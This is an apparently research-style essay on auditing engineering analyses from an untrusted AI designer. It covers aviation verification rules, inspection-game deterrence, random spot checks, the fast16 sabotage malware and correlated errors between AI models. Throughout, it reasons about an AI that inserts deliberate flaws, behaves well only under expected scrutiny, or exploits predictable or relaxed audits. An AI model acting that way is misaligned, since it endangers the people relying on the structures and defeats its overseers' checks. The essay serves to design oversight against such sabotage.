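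Experience from other projects can reveal load cases that the codes don't mention. Gudmestad describes an example from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform on a single concrete column. Engineers working on another type of platform had noticed large oscillations, so the Draugen team ran late tests in a wave tank. The tests revealed "ringing", a vibration set off by steep, large waves. In some cross-sections it raised stresses up to 70% above what the original design had allowed for. Re-deriving the original load cases exactly would not have found this. The team changed the column, and the builders of a much larger platform, Troll, ran the same tests and made the same changes.

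Troll had another problem that ordinary strength calculations could miss. Late in construction, engineers realised that layers of concrete might shift against each other and shear through the glass-fibre pipes that ran between them. This could flood the shafts and sink the platform even if each column was strong enough for its loads. The calculated chance of a leak in at least one of the larger pipes was 26%.

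### How European aviation decides what to verify

Aircraft authorities also have more analyses than they can check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a method called level of involvement, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has kept a version of it. Under the CAA's rule, *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, the authority decides how much to verify based on how likely the design is to break a requirement without anyone having noticed, and how much harm this could do.

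The guidance to this rule, CAA's *AMC 21.B.100(a) and 21.A.15(b)(6)*, sets out the procedure. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first divides its evidence into groups that the authority can assess separately. Each group then goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether it is novel. New materials count, and so do a change of software and the use of simulation in place of a test. Something familiar to the industry is still novel if this applicant hasn't used it before.
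2. Decide whether it is complex. One example is an analysis that is sensitive to assumptions and could result in a small margin of safety.
3. Rate the applicant's past performance as high, medium, low or unknown, using audits and earlier projects.
4. Combine these three answers into a likelihood, from very low to high.
5. Decide whether an unnoticed breach would be critical, for example because it could contribute to a catastrophic failure.
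6. Combine likelihood and criticality into a risk class from 1 to 4.

The table merges the two look-up tables in the guidance. In each cell, the first number is the class for a non-critical item and the second is the class for a critical one.

| Past performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Medium | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
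| Low or unknown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

In class 1, the authority verifies nothing. In class 2, it typically reviews a small part of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and takes part in some tests. In class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and takes part in many tests. The authority can adjust a class if it records its reasons. EASA (2024) notes that the authority may look at any of the applicant's data, whatever the class.

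One example is the strength analysis of a metal fitting that joins an aircraft's tail to its fuselage. The manufacturer has used the same material, layout and method for years, so the item is not novel. Four bolts hold the fitting, more than it needs to stay in place, so the calculated load on each bolt depends on how stiff the analyst assumes the surrounding structure to be. EASA lists the difficulty of representing such supports in a finite element model as an example of complexity, so the item is complex. The item is also critical, because losing the tail would be catastrophic.

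If the manufacturer has a high performance rating, this item falls into class 2 and the authority reviews a small part of the data. A medium rating puts it in class 3, and an unknown rating puts it in class 4. If a manufacturer with a high rating also persuaded the authority that the analysis was not complex, the item would fall into class 1 and the authority would not verify it, although an error could bring down the aircraft.

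If these aviation rules had applied to Sleipner, its class would have depended heavily on such labels. Its tricell analysis was clearly critical, and the contractor had a good record, since this was the twelfth platform in a successful series. Whether the analysis was novel is debatable. The contractor was taking responsibility for the analysis of the whole platform for the first time, and was using a different program from before. Gudmestad reports that the team was not fully familiar with that program, while Wackers reports that the contractor had used it in ten large studies. The analysis would have been in class 1 if the authority had accepted that it was neither novel nor complex, and in class 3 if the authority had judged it to be both.

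### What rating should an untrusted AI designer get?

The applicant proposes the level of involvement, and the authority reviews the proposal and decides. Under the guidance, both sides should act "in mutual trust" so that this doesn't delay the project. An untrusted AI designer should not make the proposal, because it could describe a flawed analysis as routine. The auditors can assign the labels themselves, perhaps starting from a trusted model's draft. When in doubt, they should choose the stricter label, as the guidance recommends when complexity or criticality is uncertain early on.

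The most suitable performance rating for the AI designer is "unknown", which the guidance prescribes for fundamentally new organisations. Under the table, no analysis can then be in class 1, and no critical analysis can be below class 3. The designer should not inherit a high rating from the company that uses it, because the company earned that rating with work by human engineers. Whether a good record could ever earn the designer a better rating depends on how it behaves when it expects an audit.

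The guidance exempts work from verification if it is identical to something the authority has already approved. Auditors should confirm that the work is identical before they use this exemption. In the GKN trial, only the loads had changed, but that created two ways for errors to go unnoticed.

This approach takes a lot of auditing time. A change of tools counts as novel, so at first every analysis from an AI designer would be in class 3 or 4. If the auditors took "a large amount" of data to mean a quarter of the 400 analyses, re-deriving them would take 2,000 hours, two and a half times the budget. The method saves effort mainly by trusting applicants with good records, and most of that saving disappears when the designer is untrusted. The auditors would still have to rank the analyses within each class by their own rough estimates of the margins and by sensitivity to assumptions, and reserve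 some random checks for the lowest-ranked.

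## What changes when the designer expects an audit?

The sampling formula takes the flaws as given, but a designer that expects an audit can decide whether a flaw is worth the risk of being caught. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies this problem for an inspector who can examine only a few items from an assembly line, or a few seismic events that might be nuclear tests. The inspector has to allow for the other side tampering with the items to make detection less likely. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may break the rules if it expects to gain.

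### When a flaw is a bad bet

Suppose an undetected flaw is worth g to the designer, getting caught costs it k, and honest work counts as zero. The auditors re-derive each analysis with probability p. If d is the identification probability, the designer gets caught with probability p × d, so on average the flaw is worth:

(1 − pd) × g − pd × k

This is less than zero, and cheating does not pay, when:

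pd > g ÷ (g + k)

Suppose the designer would lose four times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful flaw. The right-hand side is then 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. With an identification probability of 0.8, p has to be above 0.25, so the auditors must re-derive more than 100 of the 400 analyses. The table gives the result for other losses.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | pd must exceed | Spot checks needed among 400 |
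|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | impossible |
| Equal | 0.5 | more than 250 |
| 4 times | 0.2 | more than 100 |
| 9 times | 0.1 | more than 50 |
| 19 times | 0.05 | more than 25 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | more than 5 |

Deterring a single flaw can take far fewer checks than the 380 needed to include it in the sample with 95% probability, provided the designer has a lot to lose. The 40 checks in the budget have an 8% chance of catching the flaw, which is enough to deter it if the designer would lose more than 11.5 times as much from being caught as it would gain from going undetected.

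Poor checks limit deterrence, however many the auditors run. If re-derivation detects only 15% of a certain kind of flaw, pd can't exceed 0.15 even if the auditors check everything, so a loss of four times the gain is too small to deter the designer.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they penalize honest work. If the users impose the full loss k whenever a check raises an alarm, and checks raise alarms on a fraction a of sound analyses, the condition becomes p > g ÷ (d(g + k) − ak). In the worked case, a false alarm rate of 20% raises the number of checks needed from 100 to 125, and a rate of 50% raises it to 200. The users should therefore confirm that a flaw is real before they impose any penalty.

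### Why auditors gain by committing in advance

Auditors might decide case by case whether a check is worthwhile, without committing to a policy in advance. If the designer were always honest, they would save money by not checking, and the designer would then benefit from introducing flaws again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that in games of this kind the only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. The inspector checks just often enough that the other party does equally well by cheating or being honest, and that party cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost.

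In the worked case, we also assume that the users lose the equivalent of 20,000 expert hours when a flaw is accepted. We treat each analysis as a separate game and ignore the effort of repairing flaws that the auditors catch. Under these assumptions, the auditors re-derive a quarter of the analyses and the designer puts a flaw in one in 800. For each analysis, the users spend an average of 5 hours on checking and lose the equivalent of another 20 hours to flaws that get through.

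If the auditors can commit to checking slightly more than a quarter of the analyses, whatever they come to think of the designer, honesty becomes the designer's better choice. The losses from deliberate flaws disappear, leaving only the checking time, which averages about 5 hours per analysis. Over 400 analyses, the total falls from 10,000 hours to about 2,000, although the auditors do almost the same amount of checking.

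The game theorist Michael Maschler described this advantage in 1966. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls it leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms, and finds that the inspected party complies under reasonable assumptions.

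The promise to audit is hard to keep. Once the designer is honest, each check looks like a waste of 20 hours, and managers whose project is late or over budget will want to drop some. At Sleipner, the owner was trying to save money when it turned down a separate analysis of the critical regions. An organisation can make its promise more credible by setting the audit money aside before the project starts and giving control of it to someone who doesn't answer to the project manager.

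Auditors can announce their policy without revealing which analyses they will check. Von Stengel describes an inspector who commits to a probability and then uses something like a roulette wheel to decide each case. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a March 2026 paper on checking work that a cloud company does on AI models, goes further and keeps the whole sampling strategy secret. Auditors can combine these approaches by publishing a minimum probability of checking each analysis and keeping any extra, targeted checks secret.

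### Fix the work before drawing the sample

The system in that paper, AFTUNE, has the cloud company record intermediate results as it trains or runs a model. The company also sends the client a hash of each result, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. The client later picks parts of the computation at random and has a protected area of the company's hardware repeat them. Since the client already holds the hashes, the company can't correct a part undetected after learning the client has chosen it.

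The recording lengthened training by 11 to 36% for the two language models tested, mostly because computing the hashes took time. Engineering files are much smaller, so hashing 400 analyses takes almost no time. The auditors should collect hashes of the input files, models, results and reports before they make the draw. If the designer revises an analysis afterwards, the new version should go into a new draw.

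It is also better to wait until all the work is finished before auditing it. The AFTUNE paper warns that early checks can reveal how often the client checks and which parts it tends to check, and recommends checking afterwards when feasible. Dresher's game shows how much the timing can matter. Suppose the designer makes three deliveries, at most one of which contains a flaw, and the auditors can fully audit only one. A full audit always finds the flaw if there is one, and the designer loses as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding.

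If the auditors must decide after each delivery whether to audit it, and the designer can see whether they have used their audit, von Stengel's formulas give their best plan, which is to audit the first delivery with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The last delivery gets more weight because a designer that has seen the audit happen knows that no later delivery will be audited. Even with this plan, a flaw is worth half of g on average.

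If the auditors wait for all three deliveries and then pick one at random, they catch the designer a third of the time, and the flaw is worth only a third of g. That is still enough to tempt the designer, but it is an improvement and requires no extra auditing.

Projects often can't wait, because construction starts before the last analyses are complete. The auditors can then decide independently for each delivery whether to audit it, with a probability of 1/3 each time. This also holds the value of the flaw to a third of g, because past audits no longer help the designer predict future ones. But the number of audits can vary from none to three, so the organisation needs a reserve to keep the budget from running out early. In von Stengel's game with a committed inspector, the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain and breaks them whenever it can after that.

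The selection of analyses to audit must be unpredictable. A fixed pattern, such as every tenth analysis, gives the right number of checks but no deterrence. The designer should not write or run the program that makes the selection. Rolling dice in front of witnesses would be enough.

Every class of analysis, including work that everyone considers routine, also needs some chance of an audit. If p is zero, pd is zero, and no loss is large enough to deter the designer from including a flaw. The lowest class in the aviation scheme has this problem if an authority applies the scheme literally. Auditors can still give critical analyses a higher probability of an audit.

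The auditor must also choose between checking a few analyses thoroughly and checking many lightly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines an inspector who is watching two parties and may miss violations. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, and divide the time between both if it adds less. A re-derivation may show very little until it is finished and there is a result to compare, so it makes sense to choose analyses at random and complete each one. Screening finds the easy mistakes in the first few minutes, so it makes sense to spread it over all 400 analyses.

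### Does a clean record justify fewer checks?

Factories usually inspect less when quality has been good. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* summarises a US scheme, Military Standard 105E, that works this way. A customer can move from normal to reduced inspection after ten batches in a row pass, and goes back to normal if one fails. If the customer rejects two out of five consecutive batches, it moves to tightened inspection, and it stops inspecting under the scheme after five batches in a row on tightened inspection.

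The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also lets customers skip inspecting some batches if quality is consistently good, which it presents as an incentive for the producer. It applies to a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. If there are several processes, the customer has to treat each one separately.

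This makes sense for honest error. Suppose a careless designer leaves 20 flawed analyses in every delivery of 400. Forty perfect spot checks would miss all of them about 12% of the time, so the chance of passing ten such audits in a row is less than one in a billion. Ten clean audits therefore rule out that degree of carelessness, as long as the designer and the kind of work stay the same.

The ten audits reveal almost nothing about a designer that behaves well while it expects close scrutiny. If the users were 90% sure of the designer before the audits, and their only worry was sabotage when it didn't expect such scrutiny, they should still be 90% sure afterwards.

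Relaxing the checks also changes the designer's incentives. In the worked case, 110 spot checks are enough for deterrence, because pd is 0.22. If the auditors halve the number of checks after ten clean deliveries, pd falls to 0.11 and inserting a flaw becomes worth the risk for the designer. Anyone who knows the rule can predict when this will happen.

Relaxing inspection has some advantages even with an untrusted designer. Audits are expensive, and a designer that values lighter inspection has more to lose by getting caught, which raises k. Auditors could reasonably compromise by cutting back the checks aimed at carelessness, such as repeated reviews of a familiar type of model, while keeping the minimum probability of a random re-derivation. The rules for tightening inspection after failures don't carry the risk that relaxing it does, so auditors can adopt them as they are. ISO's option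 of skipping batches is also less risky than it sounds, because the batches are skipped at random and the producer can't know which.

### Spot checks on unknown machines

Volunteer computing is closer to the problem of an untrusted designer than a factory is. Projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent pieces of a large computation to hundreds of thousands of home computers. Anyone could join, so some participants might return false results on purpose. Sarmenta's MIT doctoral thesis, *Volunteer Computing* (2001), proposed having the project's server spot-check each machine at random, using pieces whose correct result it already has or can compute later. If a machine fails a check, the server discards all of that machine's results, has other machines redo the work, and bars the machine if it can.

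Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives a bound on the share of wrong results that remain, even if the saboteurs choose the most damaging rate of sabotage:

error rate ≤ about f ÷ ((1 − f) × q × n × e)

Here f is the share of machines that are saboteurs, q is the probability of a spot check, n is the number of pieces of work each machine handles, and e is about 2.718. If 10% of machines are saboteurs, each machine handles 50 pieces, and the server checks 10% of the time, at most about 0.8% of the final results are wrong. The checks make the computation 11% slower, while the usual alternative, giving each piece to several machines and taking a vote, at least doubles the work.

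Such light checking is effective because past results are thrown out after a single failed check. The saboteur then loses all its earlier successes, so the longer it has been sabotaging, the more it has to lose. In engineering, it loses more if users can still withdraw the earlier analyses, and much less once somebody has built the structure.

The bound gets worse if saboteurs can return under new names, because they can leave before a check catches them. An AI designer can run as many copies or appear under a new product name, so auditors should attach the record to the underlying model. A deliberate flaw in one copy's work then casts doubt on every copy's work.

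Other parts of the method fit less well. An error rate of 0.8% would still leave about three flawed analyses out of 400. Sarmenta reached much lower error rates by combining spot checks with votes and giving machines more credibility as they passed more checks. In simulations where a fifth of the machines were saboteurs, this combination reached an error rate of one in a million with about three times the work of doing each job once, compared with more than 32 times for simple voting. But voting works only if a majority of the machines are honest and work independently, and all 400 analyses may come from one designer.

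The credibility score has the same weakness as a clean factory record, because the thesis assumes that each saboteur returns false results at a constant rate.

### What repeated audits add

The AFTUNE paper points out that the chance of detection grows over repeated audits. If every delivery contains one flaw, and 40 spot checks have an 8% chance of finding it each time, the chance that the auditors have found at least one flaw after T deliveries is:

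1 − 0.92^T

This passes 50% at the ninth delivery and 95% at the thirty-sixth. Small audits are therefore quite good at exposing a flaw that the designer repeats, but they are no more likely to expose a one-time flaw when there are more sound deliveries before or after it.

The same contrast appears within a single AFTUNE audit. If a cloud company skipped half the training steps it had promised, checking 5% of the computation would reveal it 99.3% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, the client would have to check half the computation for a 50% chance of noticing.

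Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies agreements with a critical time, within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For a structure, the critical time might end when the concrete hardens or when the first people move in. If the thirty-sixth audit reveals a habit of sabotage, users can re-derive the earlier analyses, but some of the structures based on them may already be in use.

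Getting caught would end a designer's future opportunities, but how much a long working relationship strengthens deterrence depends on why the designer values those opportunities. A designer that values continued use for its own sake, or for the good work it can do, would lose something it cares about. A designer that values only the chance to sabotage later work may avoid risking a minor flaw now to protect that chance, but this gives it no reason to hold back on the delivery that matters most. Auditors should therefore raise the audit probability when the stakes rise, however good the designer's record is.

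### Can an AI be deterred?

Inspection games were developed for states and companies, which have obvious things to lose. An AI designer can't be fined or imprisoned. Its users can abandon it, restrict it, or have its developer retrain it, but these count as losses in the game only if the designer's choices take them into account.

The prospect of an audit might deter an AI designer. Almost any goal that an AI could advance through its work is easier to pursue if people keep using it, so losing its position could matter to it even if it doesn't fear punishment. Some AI models have also behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested, which suggests that expecting scrutiny can affect what they do. Deterrence also doesn't require the designer to calculate precisely, only to tend to avoid bad bets.

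The doubts are at least as serious. Nobody knows how to measure g or k for an AI, so we can't tell which row of the table applies. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a designer may have little future use to lose. If it cares about one outcome far more than about anything that could happen to it afterwards, g is much larger than k and the required pd approaches 1. The designer also has to know about the audit policy and believe it, and a promise of random audits in its instructions may not convince it.

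The company that supplies the designer is easier to deter. It has contracts, a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, and a credible audit gives it a reason to test its AI more carefully before selling it. But this works only to the extent that the company can detect sabotage, which is the same problem the users have.

It is safest to choose the number of checks based on the flaws they are likely to find, and to treat any deterrence as a bonus. Spot checks are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the designer cares about the result, and they also find honest mistakes, which no threat can prevent. A flaw that users catch and correct in time does no harm, and finding it gives them reason to be wary of the rest of the delivery.

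Whether detection alone justifies spot checks depends on the harm at stake. If a single flaw would do harm equivalent to 20,000 hours of work, spending 800 hours on 40 spot checks is worthwhile only if the delivery has at least a 50% chance of containing one. The loss of Sleipner A, about US$700 million, equals 7 million hours at US$100 an hour. With that much at stake, the same 40 checks are worthwhile even if the chance of a fatal flaw is only about one in 700.

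## When is a re-derivation independent?

A re-derivation can't reveal a common-mode error, because the two results agree. How often such errors occur depends on what the two analyses share.

### Six ways to repeat an analysis

Auditors can do anything from running the same file again to breaking a real part in a test rig.

| What the auditors do | Flaws it can reveal | What it still shares with the original |
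|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same file | A report that doesn't match the solver's output | Computer, solver, model, requirements |
| Rerun it on another machine | Faulty hardware, tampering with one computer | Solver, model, requirements, perhaps the network |
| Use another solver | Programming errors in the first solver | Mesh, supports, loads, requirements |
| Rebuild the model from the requirements | Wrong loads, supports, units or mesh | The analyst's habits, the software, the requirements |
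| Have a different team do so with different tools | Misreadings and software faults peculiar to the first team | Requirements, handbooks, professional training |
| Test a physical specimen | Wrong material data, wrong theory, failures nobody modelled | The list of load cases |

Running the designer's file again, even in another solver, is not a re-derivation. Japan's compulsory second review is often a rerun of this kind.

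Checking an analysis with a second solver may reveal less than expected. At Sleipner, another program given the same distorted mesh would probably have miscalculated the wall's shear in much the same way.

Even a physical test can share an error with the analysis, because both rely on the same requirements. Suppose the requirements for the pump bracket wrongly give the start-up force as 6,000 newtons. With a safety factor of 1.5, the test engineers would load the bracket to 9,000 newtons. The stress would reach 135 MPa, well below the steel's limit of 250 MPa, and the bracket would pass. The correct test load is 18,000 newtons, which would produce 270 MPa and bend the bracket. Tests are better at finding effects that nobody had thought to calculate, such as those found in the wave-tank tests for the Draugen platform.

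A more thorough repetition does not necessarily have the benefits of a simpler one. For example, if an engineer rebuilds the model from the requirements but runs it on the designer's computer, the result still depends on that computer.

### fast16

*fast16* (April 2026), by the computer security company SentinelOne, describes a real example of this risk, sabotage software whose main parts date from 2005. The software altered the results of engineering and scientific programs and spread to other Windows computers on the same network. SentinelOne believes the attackers wanted an entire site to get equivalent wrong answers.

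According to SentinelOne, checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated fast16's sabotage. But if the second computer was on the same network, fast16 could have infected it too. An engineer who doubted a result and asked a colleague to repeat the calculation might have got the same wrong number and accepted it.

SentinelOne named three programs as likely targets: LS-DYNA, used for crash simulations, PKPM, for structural design, and MOHID, for modelling water. Symantec's *Fast16*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in May, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions. Symantec concluded that the attackers wanted to disrupt simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to hold back nuclear weapons research. Therefore, an ordinary test problem would probably have given the right answer even on an infected machine.

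Switching to different software might not have helped either. Symantec found that fast16 targeted up to ten builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and that the attackers seem to have added an older build after a newer one. This order suggests that users may have noticed something odd and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. An engineer who compared results from the two programs could have been comparing two altered results, although these would not necessarily have matched.

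Nobody outside the target organization knows how the users reacted. Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies in the output. Antivirus software would have been little help, since one of the files spent nearly a decade on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, with almost no detections. The attackers designed fast16 not to spread beyond the target's network, so rerunning the analysis with a clean copy of the engineering software on an isolated computer would have been a good check.

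### The limit that shared flaws set

Suppose that a share c of the designer's flaws would also occur in the second analysis and produce the same wrong result. Comparing the two analyses can't reveal these flaws, even if the auditors notice every difference and trace it to its cause. So:

share of flaws found ≤ 1 − c

The identification probability can't exceed 1 − c on average. If c is 0.3, re-deriving all 400 analyses finds at most 70% of the flaws on average, and 40 random spot checks have at most a 7% chance of finding any given flaw.

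The formula also shows how much extra independence is worth. Lowering c from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the limit from 60% to 80%, so for a single flaw, 40 of the more independent checks are as good as 53 of the less independent ones. If the less independent check takes 20 hours, the more independent one is worth using if it takes less than about 27 hours.

Measuring c is difficult. Flaws that auditors found by comparing two analyses are flaws that the two did not share, so an estimate based on them would always be zero. Planting errors in the designer's analysis doesn't help, because the second AI never sees that analysis. Auditors need flaws that the designer made on its own and that were found in some other way, such as a physical test or a failure in service. They can then have the second AI do the same analyses and count how often it makes the same mistake.

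### Separate programmers, same mistakes

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The calculated benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and published the experiment in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

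Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with a reference program's.

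Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute such mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods. They don't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment.

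They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, c could be higher for an AI designer that has already checked its own work, because the remaining flaws are the ones another analyst is likely to repeat.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a joint failure even when two programs gave different wrong outputs, which a comparison would have exposed, so the tenfold excess does not directly measure c. They concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

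### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Of those, 27 never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

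The most common mistake was again geometric. Under the specification, each program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Using different agent systems only slightly reduced shared failures. Ron and colleagues found that, among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

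Asking the same model again in a different way adds little independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, but only 24% when the same model wrote all five. Varying the instructions, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

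Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

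Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide formulas from which one can calculate c for true-or-false judgements. Let p₁ be the designer's error rate, p₂ the checker's error rate, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. Then:

c = p₂ + ρ × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₁) ÷ p₁)

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Suppose the designer and the checker are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, c, the chance that the checker is wrong when the designer is wrong, would be 0.05. It is 0.39 at a correlation of 0.36 and 0.30 at a correlation of 0.26, so choosing a checker from another family raises the share of the designer's errors exposed from 61% to 70%.

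That advantage disappears if the other family's model is much less accurate. A checker with a 15% error rate exposes only 45% of the designer's errors, even at a correlation of 0.26. In the tests themselves, pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

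Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. With k judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them.

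Most of this evidence comes from short questions and from models that developers have since replaced. Engineering results are numbers, and two careless arithmetic slips rarely produce the same number, but wrong assumptions often do. Anyone who assumes that the ends of the steel beam can't turn will calculate 150 MPa, whichever program or AI model they use. The value of c in engineering will therefore depend on the kind of flaw, and none of these studies measured it.

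### Favouring similar work

Shared mistakes also matter if an AI reads the designer's analysis or decides whether a difference between two analyses is important. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without access to the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

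One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

The preference can also pass through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the output of three larger ones, then had the larger models judge the small models' answers. In four of six comparisons, the small models' win rates under their own teachers were on average 16 to 28% higher than their mean win rates across the two judges. The other two comparisons showed almost no effect. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, which an engineering checker also faces, for example when it decides whether a simplification is acceptable.

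### What the second AI must not share with the designer

The designer's answer is the easiest thing to withhold. The second AI should not see the designer's results, reported margins or conclusions until it has submitted its own. Otherwise, it may settle doubtful choices in whichever way brings its results closer to the designer's. Auditors can enforce this restriction with almost no effort by setting file permissions and collecting hashes of both analyses before comparing them.

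It is also practical to re-derive the analysis with a model that has different weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A second copy of the designer has the same weights even if its instructions differ, so it is likely to repeat the designer's honest mistakes and may have the same reasons to hide deliberate ones. Products with different names can run on the same model, so the auditors should ask suppliers which model they use. They should also not assume that a different model can be trusted.

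Separate training lineage is much harder to guarantee. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data. Auditors can choose a model from another developer and compare its wrong answers with the designer's on problems with known solutions. This can rule out the most closely related models, but models from unrelated developers are still trained on much of the same public text.

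Separate software is practical for ordinary structures, which several solvers can analyze. The second AI should work on computers outside the designer's network, with programs the auditors installed from a source they trust. The designer should not have written any of the scripts the second AI uses. For unusual problems, there may be only one suitable solver. A hand formula or a physical test can then separately check the most important results.

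The two AIs must share some inputs, because both analyze the same structure against the same requirements. But the second AI should work from the original documents, not from the designer's mesh, load tables or summaries. In the GKN trial, a second AI that received the converted load file would have inherited any mistake in the 4% correction. For the few inputs that matter most, auditors can look for separate evidence, such as a strength test on the delivered steel or the pump maker's own figure for the start-up force. Repeated re-derivations can all miss an error in the requirements, so an engineer who knows the machine should review the requirements before either AI starts work.

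## What does a mismatch show, and what should follow?

Suppose an independent team redoes one of the designer's analyses and gets a stress 9% higher. One analysis may contain a mistake, or both may be reasonable. To interpret the gap, the auditors need to know how much two analyses made in good faith usually differ.

### Why honest analyses differ

Part of the difference comes from the mesh. In *Observations on CFD Verification and Validation from the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshops*, Morrison, Kleb and Vassberg describe a test in which one program calculated the length of a zone of reversed flow in a widening duct, using different numerical methods but the same physics. The calculated lengths differed widely on coarse meshes, where some methods missed the zone completely, but every method gave the same length on the finest mesh.

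A finer mesh doesn't remove differences in how analysts idealise, or simplify, the real structure. One engineer may treat a floor as a stiff plate that shares the wind load among all the walls, while another may assume that each wall carries the wind on its own part of the building.

Analysts can also make different modeling choices when they have the same material test data. In a blind contest run by Sandia National Laboratories, 21 teams received extensive measurements of a 3D-printed steel and predicted how a bar with holes and internal cavities would tear. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, attribute the discrepancies to choices made throughout the prediction process, including how each team fitted its material model to the measurements and which fracture rule it used.

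Judgement can matter more than any of these. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) gave 16 Swedish structural engineers the same five-storey concrete building and a fairly well-defined task. For one column, the highest load they calculated was three times the lowest. The forces needed to keep the building stable varied even more.

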